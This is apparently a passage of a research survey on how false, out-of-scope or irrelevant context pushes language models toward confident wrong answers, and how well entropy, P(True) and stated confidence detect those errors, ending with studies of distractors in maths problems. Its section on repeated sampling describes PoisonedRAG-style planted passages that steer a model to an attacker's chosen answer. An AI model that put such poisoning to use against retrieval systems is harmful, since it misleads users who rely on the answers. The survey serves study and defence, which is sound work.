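| Model | Told to give the answer it believes | Told to check the passage, then rely mainly on it | Warned that the passage may be deliberately misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |

Instructions account for most of the effect in o4-mini, which gave the planted answer nearly four times as often when the prompt gave priority to the passage. They account for much less of it in GPT-4.1 mini, which abandoned 74% of its correct answers even though the prompt said the passage might be wrong and told it to prefer its own belief. The prompts differ in wording as well as in which source they favour, so the gaps between columns may partly reflect wording rather than obedience.

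So a false passage can displace a known answer even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to follow it. But the clustering near zero that Zhou and colleagues found probably overstates the effect the same passages would have under a more permissive prompt, especially on models that resist them as well as GPT-5.1 does.

### True statements about the wrong year, place or person

A true passage that answers a slightly different question can suggest a wrong answer, just as a false passage can. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of passage on 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The true but out-of-scope passage says the wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1998, while the false passage says it was $5.15 on January 1, 1997. Both passages support the same wrong answer, $5.15. The question and options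 are the same with either passage, and the options also include two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

In October 2026, Wang, Chu and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt included no instructions on how to use the passages. They scored each model only on the questions it had answered correctly without context, which were between 388 and 512 of the 959. The table shows the average percentages. The rows with a correct passage exclude the questions that a model got wrong even when given that passage alone, which were under 1% of those scored.

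| Passages in the prompt | Right | Lure | Other wrong option | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | 56.8 | 29.3 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| False | 17.9 | 75.4 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Out-of-scope and correct, both orders | 98.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Correct, then false | 95.2 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| False, then correct | 58.9 | 38.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the harm from out-of-scope passages, which do not contradict it. With false passages, the average lure rate fell to 21.0%, but the false passage did almost ten times as much harm when it came before the correct one. Both passages followed the question, so the first was also closer to it, and the experiment does not show whether coming first or being closer to the question mattered.

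Lure rates varied widely around the 29.3% average. OLMo-2-13B chose the lure on 72.8% of its questions with out-of-scope passages, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. The average was 7.6% for one group of questions about locations, but 73.6% when the passage described a different person or thing with the same name. Some of the supposedly known answers were probably guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang, Chu and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly under three orderings of the options, and the lure rates fell to 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and 57.9% for false ones.

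Failing to notice the mismatch is only part of the explanation. In a separate test, the models recognized 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applying to the question. Even when a model had correctly judged the passage out of scope, it chose the lure 20.3% of the time when answering the question. Strict instructions didn't make the models more likely to choose the lure in a false passage. When told to use only applicable evidence from the passages and never to correct it with outside knowledge, they chose the lure 69.4% of the time, slightly less than with no instruction.

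### Concentration across questions and across samples

When the models in MisleadQA chose a wrong option, they chose the lure 94% of the time with out-of-scope passages and over 99% of the time with false ones. Without any passage, on the full set of 959 questions, the lure accounted for only about 52% of wrong choices.

This shows that errors concentrate on the lure across questions, but not whether repeated samples for one question would agree, because each model gave a single greedy answer. Greedy decoding picks the lure whether its probability is 0.95 or 0.40, as long as no other option is more likely. For one-letter answers without reasoning, a vote over many samples would settle on the same letter as greedy decoding, so the lure rates indicate how often a large vote would go wrong. They don't indicate the vote share, which a user would rely on for a warning.

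The multiple-choice format also makes the wrong answer planted in the passage more likely, because a model that has to pick a letter has only three wrong choices, and the passage supports one of them. In free text, the model could also misread the passage, mix two facts together or produce something unrelated, but the answers that Lai and Huang collected suggest that it rarely does. Of 6,314 free-text answers given with a false passage, 5,997 matched the planted answer, 179 were right, 129 were abstentions and only 9 were wrong in some other way. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and sorted the answers, but GPT-5.1 agreed with 99.4% of its labels.

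Those answers concern events from after the models' training, so the passage was usually the only information available. The near-total concentration may therefore not carry over to questions that a model can answer without the passage. Lai and Huang also collected only one answer per question from each combination of model and prompt, at temperature 0.

### What repeated sampling has shown

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that misleading context makes samples more alike, in *When Context Bites*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions from 2Wiki, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, along with five retrieved passages. In the attacked version, three passages were genuine and two were false ones generated with PoisonedRAG, a published method for planting a chosen answer. Over ten samples per question, answers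 varied less with the attacked passages than with the clean ones, and the model gave their tokens higher probabilities.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the attack forces "all sampling paths" to converge on the attacker's answer. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because it compares the samples' texts with each other without checking whether each contains the planted answer. They present the result in a chart without stating the values, and the result covers only one small model from 2024.

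The closest evidence for newer models comes from *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The misleading text was a wrong answer that the user suggested or that appeared in the model's own earlier turns. On 43 spatial-reasoning problems with 50 samples each, performance fell by 38%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to models repeating the error in the prompt. They found that models also tended to reproduce an example response in open-ended writing and coding, even when the example was correct.

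The reasoning test is weak evidence about vote shares for two reasons. Its score averages over all the samples, so it does not show whether the errors came from a few problems the model always got wrong or many it occasionally got wrong. Nam and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split between two tokens into roughly 98–2, so samples would repeat one another even if the underlying probabilities were close.

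Passages that mislead by accident seem to have a much milder effect on the spread of answers than passages that attackers or experimenters write to mislead, but they are common in retrieval. For *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) collected the top ten Wikipedia passages for each of 5,008 questions and counted a passage as misleading if two language models independently judged it so. Between 20.3% and 35.0% of the passages were misleading, depending on the search system, and the stronger systems tended to return more of them.

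When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the passages one at a time, the entropy of its first answer token averaged 1.22 nats with misleading passages and 1.33 with the others. The model was therefore slightly more certain with misleading passages, but 1.22 nats is still roughly the entropy of an even choice among three or four tokens. Different first tokens can begin the same answer, and the average can hide some questions where the samples all give the wrong answer suggested by the passage and others where they differ. Even so, the results from Hsu and colleagues provide little support for the idea that an ordinary misleading passage usually makes every sample agree.

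### When samples are likely to converge on the lure

Misleading context is most likely to make all the samples repeat one wrong answer when a passage presents that answer as the answer to the exact question, the model has no firm answer of its own, and no correct passage comes before the false one. A prompt that tells the model to trust the passage over its own knowledge makes this even more likely, at least for models that would otherwise reject the false answer.

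In FutureBench, prior knowledge made models much less likely to give the planted answer. When the prompt let models rely on what they believed, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer on 33% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage and on 76% of the others. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 63% and 92%.

Models keep some of their original answers however often the prompt asserts a different one. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied prompts in which a question is followed by many copies of the same claimed answer. They prove that, for a standard type of model and under idealized conditions such as an unlimited context window, the next-token probabilities settle at a limit that depends on the question. This is because attention takes a weighted average over the text, so further copies move that average toward a fixed value without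 adding to it indefinitely. On some questions the claimed answer leads at the limit, and sometimes after very few copies, while on others the original answer stays ahead at any number of copies. In those cases, a majority vote over many samples would still return the original answer.

A single misleading document can be enough to make a system adopt a false conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six configurations of deep-research systems, which search for sources over many steps and write a report. None reached the planted false conclusion without misleading documents. The average adoption rate was 54.7% with one such document, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five.

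Context that doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer may not make the samples agree on one. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on factual claims. The model was right 83.7% of the time without context, but with irrelevant passages it abstained on every question. Those responses are useless, but a user would see an abstention rather than a confident mistake.

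## Which confidence signal best flags these errors in question answering?

No confidence signal flags these errors reliably. When a retrieved passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, uncertainty scores that use token probabilities rise somewhat more often than those that measure only agreement, but both often fail to rise. P(True) does better than either on wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, although the main test of this had no distractors in its prompts. Verbalized confidence works well on plain trivia questions but much less well when the prompt contains noisy passages.

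### How a retrieved document changes the scores

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, compared several uncertainty scores with and without a document in the prompt. They drew 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from each of two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-chat and Mistral-7B. They marked each model's most likely answer as right or wrong.

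Higher values mean more uncertainty in all of their scores, which include these:

- Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers. It ignores whether the answers mean the same thing.
- Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning. Soudani and colleagues then average the negative log-probability of the groups, so their version still depends on token probabilities and need not reach zero when all ten answers agree.
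- EigV is a pure agreement score that uses only the text. It works like a count of distinct meanings, from 1 if all ten answers match to 10 if none do.

Adding a document that had nothing to do with the question lowered all three. The table gives the averages for Mistral on PopQA.

| Score | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
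| Semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| EigV | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Adding a document reduced Mistral's ten answers from about four distinct meanings to about one by this measure, whether the document was relevant or irrelevant. Predictive entropy and semantic entropy, however, stayed higher with an irrelevant document than with a relevant one. Llama-2's answers converged less, with EigV falling from 4.25 to 2.28. These averages do not show what the answers converged on, since ten refusals would agree as well as ten copies of a wrong answer from the distractor.

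When the irrelevant document left Llama-2's answer to a PopQA question unchanged, semantic entropy rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.32. This is a minor fault, since ideally it would not have changed. Over all PopQA questions, though, Llama-2's semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37, so the fall must have come from questions where the document changed the answer. Those are the questions where a warning would be most useful.

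### Why a score can fall and still rank answers well

Soudani and colleagues argue that uncertainty should rise when retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often uncertainty rose in such cases for Llama-2 with passages from Contriever, a widely used search system, and the AUROC over all answers produced with those passages. Each cell lists results for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, in that order. Eccentricity is another score based only on agreement among answers.

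| Score | Rose when a right answer turned wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 51%, 67%, 38% | 0.65, 0.68, 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 36%, 55%, 29% | 0.67, 0.73, 0.64 |
| EigV | 24%, 39%, 21% | 0.64, 0.70, 0.62 |
| Eccentricity | 19%, 31%, 18% | 0.64, 0.68, 0.62 |

Predictive entropy rose most often, yet semantic entropy had the highest AUROC on every question set. Both can be true because the percentages compare each question's scores before and after retrieval, whereas AUROC compares different questions using only their scores after retrieval.

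On PopQA, average semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41 where retrieval turned a right answer wrong, and from 5.09 to 3.01 where it turned a wrong answer right. Checking for a rise in entropy would therefore usually give no warning in either case. But after retrieval, the right answers had lower average entropy than the wrong ones, and that difference raises AUROC.

AUROC also covers many errors that retrieval did not cause. The published percentages imply that a right answer turned wrong on only about 130 to 310 of the 3,000 questions in each set. The other errors include questions the model could not answer with or without a document. Semantic entropy's higher AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it flags errors caused by distractors. Predictive entropy is better at flagging the errors that retrieval caused, though still poor. Using it this way also requires running the model twice,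 with and without the document.

### A correction that trusts the document

Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction that checks each answer against the document. It multiplies the original uncertainty by a factor:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05 E − 0.05 R₁ − 0.90 R₂) × original uncertainty

E measures how closely the answers with and without the document match. R₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well the document supports the answer given with it. A separate model estimates all three on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights using 300 validation questions per set.

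When the document changes the answer, the factor is 0.30 if the document fully supports the new answer and not the old one, and 1.20 if it supports neither. An unsupported answer therefore ends up with four times the uncertainty of a supported one that started at the same level. When MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, estimated the support, semantic entropy's AUROC rose to 0.76 on Natural Questions, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on PopQA. Semantic entropy also rose more often when a right answer turned wrong, in 47%, 67% and 41% of cases respectively.

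The method assumes that the document is accurate. A passage falsely stating that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1812 fully supports the answer 1812, so the correction would cut the uncertainty of that wrong answer by 70%. The method could help when the distractor is a true sentence saying that Robert Todd Lincoln was born in 1843, provided the fact-checking model detects that the sentence is about someone else.

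### Errors that every sample repeats

Zhou and colleagues found that misleading passages can produce consistently wrong responses. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined consistent errors on questions without passages. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, had the same meaning. They then tested how well each signal separated these errors from correct answers, and repeated the test with an equal number of errors that varied between samples.

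The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. The probe is a small network trained to detect errors from the model's hidden states.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
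| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of the three training-free signals to the worst, partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. Every wrong answer in the self-consistent group had perfect agreement, and no right answer can have more. If the score used only sample counts, a right answer with perfect agreement would tie with every wrong one, and any other right answer would rank below them all. The AUROC would then be half the fraction of right answers with perfect agreement, so it could not exceed 0.5. For instance, an AUROC of 0.45 would mean that 90% of the right answers had perfect agreement. The AUROC can be slightly higher when the calculation also uses token probabilities.

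The selection also handicaps token probability, though less severely, because an answer that a model repeats 15 times usually has a high probability. P(True) comes from a separate prompt, so the selection affects it less directly. It beat token probability in six of the eight comparisons, but some of its lead may reflect the selection rather than better error detection. The experiment does show that P(True) retains some information about errors that sampling cannot reveal.

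That information depends on the model having learned the correct answer. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy barely beats chance, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of about 0.51 for token entropy and 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True) across four models. P(True) did much better on three sets of more ordinary questions, reaching 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when asked to check the answer. These tests used answers supplied with the questions, which may be easier to judge than a model's own mistakes.

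Self-consistent errors persist in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors on SciQ for Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling therefore missed a larger share of the remaining errors. Althoubi found a similar pattern when models used written reasoning.

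### Using a second model to check the first

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to build a cross-model probe, which works in three steps:

1. Give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier.
2. Train a probe on the verifier's hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong.
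3. Take a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model.

On self-consistent errors, this raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When the researchers trained on one question set and tested on the other, AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

Part of the gain seems to come from using a more capable model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.83, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's scored 0.87, and the two combined scored 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. But verifiers with 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the combined score to 0.84 or 0.85 even though they scored only about 0.81 alone.

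The low overlap between models may not hold for errors caused by distractors. When Wang, Chu and colleagues gave six models the same false passages in MisleadQA, the models chose the lure 75% of the time on average, so two models reading the same passage would often share the error. Tan and colleagues showed their verifier only the question and the answer. Withholding a misleading passage should help the verifier resist the lure, as long as it knows enough to judge the answer without any passage.

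### Harmless preambles that change a known answer

A distractor can cause confident errors even if it contains no lure. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after a short preamble. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. Another, which contains a few spelling mistakes, describes two students preparing for a difficult test. Neither is relevant to the answer, though the second says the students only need to pass.

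The researchers measured the certainty of each resulting error in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With all three measures, between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold.

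These errors recurred across preambles too often to be explained by noise alone. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the errors that were confident by token probability under either preamble were confident errors under both, compared with a 5% overlap for random subsets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the model more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

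Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. A method based on sample diversity let through the most errors, while predictive entropy and token probability let through fewer.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), gives a different ranking. It used more ordinary preambles, such as instructions to answer accurately. With one that told the model to "generate replies that are entirely grounded in facts and precision", Mistral's answer about which ocean contains the Java Trench changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Across models and preambles, between 4% and 14% of known answers became wrong. The table shows the percentage of errors that counted as certain, on TriviaQA and then Natural Questions, for a set of preambles that human raters had judged neutral.

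| Model | By token probability | By semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 17.6, 39.6 | 11.2, 20.0 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 22.4, 28.7 | 22.8, 31.2 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 27.4, 30.1 | 14.9, 19.7 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 24.8, 28.7 | 20.7, 24.0 |

Here semantic entropy missed fewer errors than token probability in three of the four models and slightly more in the fourth. The semantic entropy score includes token probabilities, whereas the sampling method that did badly in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measured only how much the samples differed. Each measure also had its own threshold, so a lower miss rate may partly reflect a stricter threshold, which would also flag more right answers. Together, the two studies do not establish which signal is better for these errors.

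In *HACK*, methods that prompted the model for a more truthful answer or asked it to reflect did worst on the high-certainty errors. Methods based on certainty did better, and probes on hidden states did best. P(True) also relies on the model's self-assessment, so when something in the prompt has caused the error, it may lose the advantage it had in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

Both studies gave the model three worked examples when testing its knowledge, but only one after the preamble. Some answers may therefore have changed because the model had fewer examples rather than because of the preamble.

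### Asking the model how confident it is

Without distractors, recent models give useful confidence estimates. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, and P(True) scored 0.96 and 0.92. Agreement with three further samples scored only 0.79 and 0.77. All three samples repeated the wrong answer for two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine.

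With so few errors, a single question can change the AUROC by more than 0.1. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement, which puts sampling at a disadvantage. Self-reported confidence depended on how the request was worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8.

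A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "very high".

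Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own brought confidence closer to accuracy, but this may do little to flag lures. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so it would not change if ownership raised confidence in every answer by the same amount.

A bigger problem arises if confidence follows the model's choice of answer rather than the evidence for it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on PopQA and found that replacing the model's wrong answer with another, equally plausible wrong answer lowered its confidence. The study concludes that verbalized confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. If a distractor leads a model to choose the lure, that commitment would raise the model's confidence in the lure.

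### Suggestibility

Another weakness of P(True) is that mentioning an answer can make a model more inclined to accept it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should total at most 100%.

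Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B for P(True) on ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The ten values for a question often summed to more than 1, and the sum was higher on average for questions the model had answered incorrectly. A high P(True) is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the model gives several rival answers similarly high values.

When the confidences of all the candidates add up to more than 1, their correction divides the confidence in the main answer by that total. In the birth-year example, 0.6 becomes 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. With four incompatible years at 0.6 each, it would become 0.25. The full formula gives less weight to candidates that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. "Distractors" in the title refers to these alternative answers, which the model generates itself, not to misleading text supplied with the question.

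The final score averages this corrected confidence with a self-consistency score. Combining them makes sense because the two can disagree. The candidate the model was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. With ten model calls, the combined score was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100 calls.

This correction suits a model that would accept almost any answer. But a passage that states a lure supports that answer and contradicts the others. If the confidence prompts also include the passage, the model may give the lure 0.9 and each alternative close to zero, so the total stays near 1 and the correction changes almost nothing. The self-consistency half of the score would also be high if every sample repeated the lure.

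### Stated confidence with noisy passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested verbalized confidence with passages in the prompt, first using three passages per question from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. For four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC across four question sets ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and the search system. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was above 40 percentage points for every model.

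Liu and colleagues tested which passages caused the harm by giving two of the models a correct passage and two noisy ones written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the effects relative to the correct passage alone, averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts.

| Added passages | Fall in AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Average stated confidence |
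|---|---|---|---|
| False | 9.1% | 16.1% | About the same |
| On topic, but without the answer | 4.6% | 10.7% | Higher |
| Irrelevant | 8.6% | 15.7% | Higher |

Confidence stayed level when false passages contradicted the correct one, though it should have fallen. It rose when the added passages were irrelevant, though they should have had no effect. The irrelevant passages reduced the AUROC almost as much as the false ones. Because a correct passage was always present, the results may understate the harm from a misleading passage on its own.

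Extra context can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in fixed pieces of its own reasoning, with and without additional context in the prompt. Its confidence was higher, on average, with the added context.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges whether each passage is useful before giving its answer and confidence. This reduced the calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. One of their rules has the model fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. Soudani and colleagues' correction instead relies on the document, so the two approaches would suit different sources. Falling back on prior knowledge protects against false passages but loses new information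 from correct ones.

### A case where sampling did better

Sampling sometimes reveals uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, September 2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. Yet five sampled answers to the same question often disagreed. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 when the right answer was B, and its five samples were D, A, B, D and C.

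These figures cannot both describe the same short answer. If the model gave "D" a probability above 0.999, five samples would all be "D" more than 99.5% of the time. At Mudgal's temperature of 0.7, they would agree even more often.

The length of the samples may explain the difference. Mudgal allowed up to 128 tokens per answer, and the sampling method typically used about 640 tokens per question, enough for five answers of maximum length. The answers used to calculate token entropy were often only two to five tokens long. If the samples were longer texts from which software extracted a letter, the letters could differ because the text before them differed each time. The comparison would then partly reflect answer length, not only how uncertainty was measured.

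Mudgal tested semantic entropy by sending high-entropy questions to a stronger model. Accuracy rose by an average of 26 percentage points when SmolLM2-360M sent its uncertain questions to Phi-3.5-mini, which is about ten times its size. But a stronger model would also improve accuracy on randomly chosen questions, and the small model sent it 80% of the questions in one set. Each test used only 20 to 50 questions, and none contained distractors.

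Even in this study, sampling failed to flag wrong answers from one model, Gemma3-1B. The model repeated the same wrong answers across samples, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and did not trigger a call to the larger model.

### Choosing between the signals

The evidence is too mixed to recommend either token probability or sampling agreement over the other for flagging errors caused by distractors. Predictive entropy was better at detecting when retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one, but semantic entropy ranked answers better overall and missed fewer confident errors in most of the models tested in *HACK*. Both signals are also computed from the prompt that contains the distractor, so a wrong answer that the distractor makes likely tends to score as confident on both.

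P(True) and verbalized confidence can catch these errors if the model judges its answer in a new prompt, but this depends heavily on whether that prompt repeats the misleading passage. If the prompt includes a passage that gives Lincoln's birth year as 1812, that answer looks well supported. A model that knows the right year is more likely to reject 1812 when the passage is left out, but it would then also doubt correct answers that it could have learned only from a passage, such as the result of a recent election.

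This may explain why self-assessment looks better in some studies than in others. Tan and colleagues used no passages, so nothing in the second prompt could support the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had the model give its answer and confidence together, with the passages in the prompt. On Natural Questions with passages from Contriever, verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.75 across their four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-2 with the same search system. The models, number of passages and marking rules differed, but these figures don't suggest that asking for confidence with the passages in the prompt is much better than sampling.

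A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies ran, would collect lures that a model repeats in every sample, then measure P(True) for each with and without the misleading passage. It would also need newer models. The tests with retrieved passages used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strong results for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash come from 99 questions without passages.

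## Do distractors have the same effect in mathematics?

Distractors also lower accuracy in mathematics, but they do not always lead a model to the same wrong answer. A sentence that only adds a stray number can cause different errors in different solutions, and a majority vote then recovers much of the lost accuracy. A remark that suggests a particular calculation is more dangerous because it can cause the same error in many solutions. Researchers have compared confidence signals on ordinary mathematics problems, but no published study appears to compare vote share, token probability and verbalized confidence on problems with distractors.

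### One irrelevant sentence, twenty samples

Shi and colleagues found that voting partly protected models against irrelevant sentences. They made 58,052 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added from a template. They tested code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, on 4,000 of the variants, comparing a single greedy answer with a vote over 20 samples at temperature 0.7. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four kinds of prompt.

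| Prompt | Original, one answer | Original, vote | With distractor, one answer | With distractor, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with reasoning steps | 95.0 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| Example split into sub-questions | 94.0 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Example written as a program | 83.0 | 91.0 | 54.4 | 74.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0 | 76.0 | 29.0 | 64.3 |

With the ordinary reasoning example, the distractor lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points when the model answered once and by 7.9 when its answer was the most common of several samples. So on many variants, the added sentence made the greedy answer wrong without making any one wrong answer the most common.

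One of the published examples suggests why. Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs her $48. The distractor is an added sentence saying that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Three of the prompts led to different wrong answers of $96, $960 and $192, and only the $960 answer used the 10 from the distractor. These answers came from different prompts rather than repeated samples of one prompt, but they show that an irrelevant sentence can cause several unrelated mistakes.

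### Why a right answer among the samples is not enough

For the first two prompts in the table, at least one of the 20 samples was right on 99.7% of the variants, but a user without an answer key doesn't know which sample to pick. The vote chose the right answer on 88.1% and 93.4% of the variants. On another 11.6% and 6.3%, the right answer was among the samples but the vote chose a wrong one. The gap was much wider without a worked example, where the right answer appeared on 96.5% of the variants and the vote chose it on 64.3%.

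Such gaps arise when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.25 and one wrong answer has 0.60, 20 samples include the right answer at least once 99.7% of the time, but the vote selects that wrong answer about 96% of the time.

The errors that survived voting clustered on particular problems. Even the best method got every tested variant right for only 45 of the 100 original problems. With about 40 variants per problem and an accuracy of 93.4%, randomly scattered errors would have left only about 7 problems with every variant right. The same method solved 99 of the original problems, so some problems must be far easier to disrupt than others. Shi and colleagues did not publish vote shares, so their results don't show whether the wrong majorities were narrow or nearly unanimous.

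Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was on topic. With the ordinary reasoning example and a single answer, it was 63.1%, compared with 80.7% when the sentence was off topic.

### Remarks that become arithmetic

A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested remarks that look relevant to the calculation. The test is called GSM-NoOp because the added remark should lead to no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the small open model Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

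This error is the concentrated kind, like subtracting the small apples. The remark supplies a number and suggests an operation, so many solutions can include the same subtraction and arrive at 185. A fact about a neighbour's shampoo gives the model no such obvious step.

Accuracy fell for every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. They report that models often turn irrelevant remarks into operations, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. In one follow-up, the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the remark. This helped some models a great deal but barely helped others, which evidently weren't failing because they lacked the method.

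Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding and collected one answer per question, so the matching answers of 185 show only that two models made the same mistake. This suggests that repeated samples would too, but GSM-NoOp provides no vote shares to confirm it.

### Do newer models still fall for these remarks?

Newer models do much better without the ambiguous remarks, but so does an older one. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. On this full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

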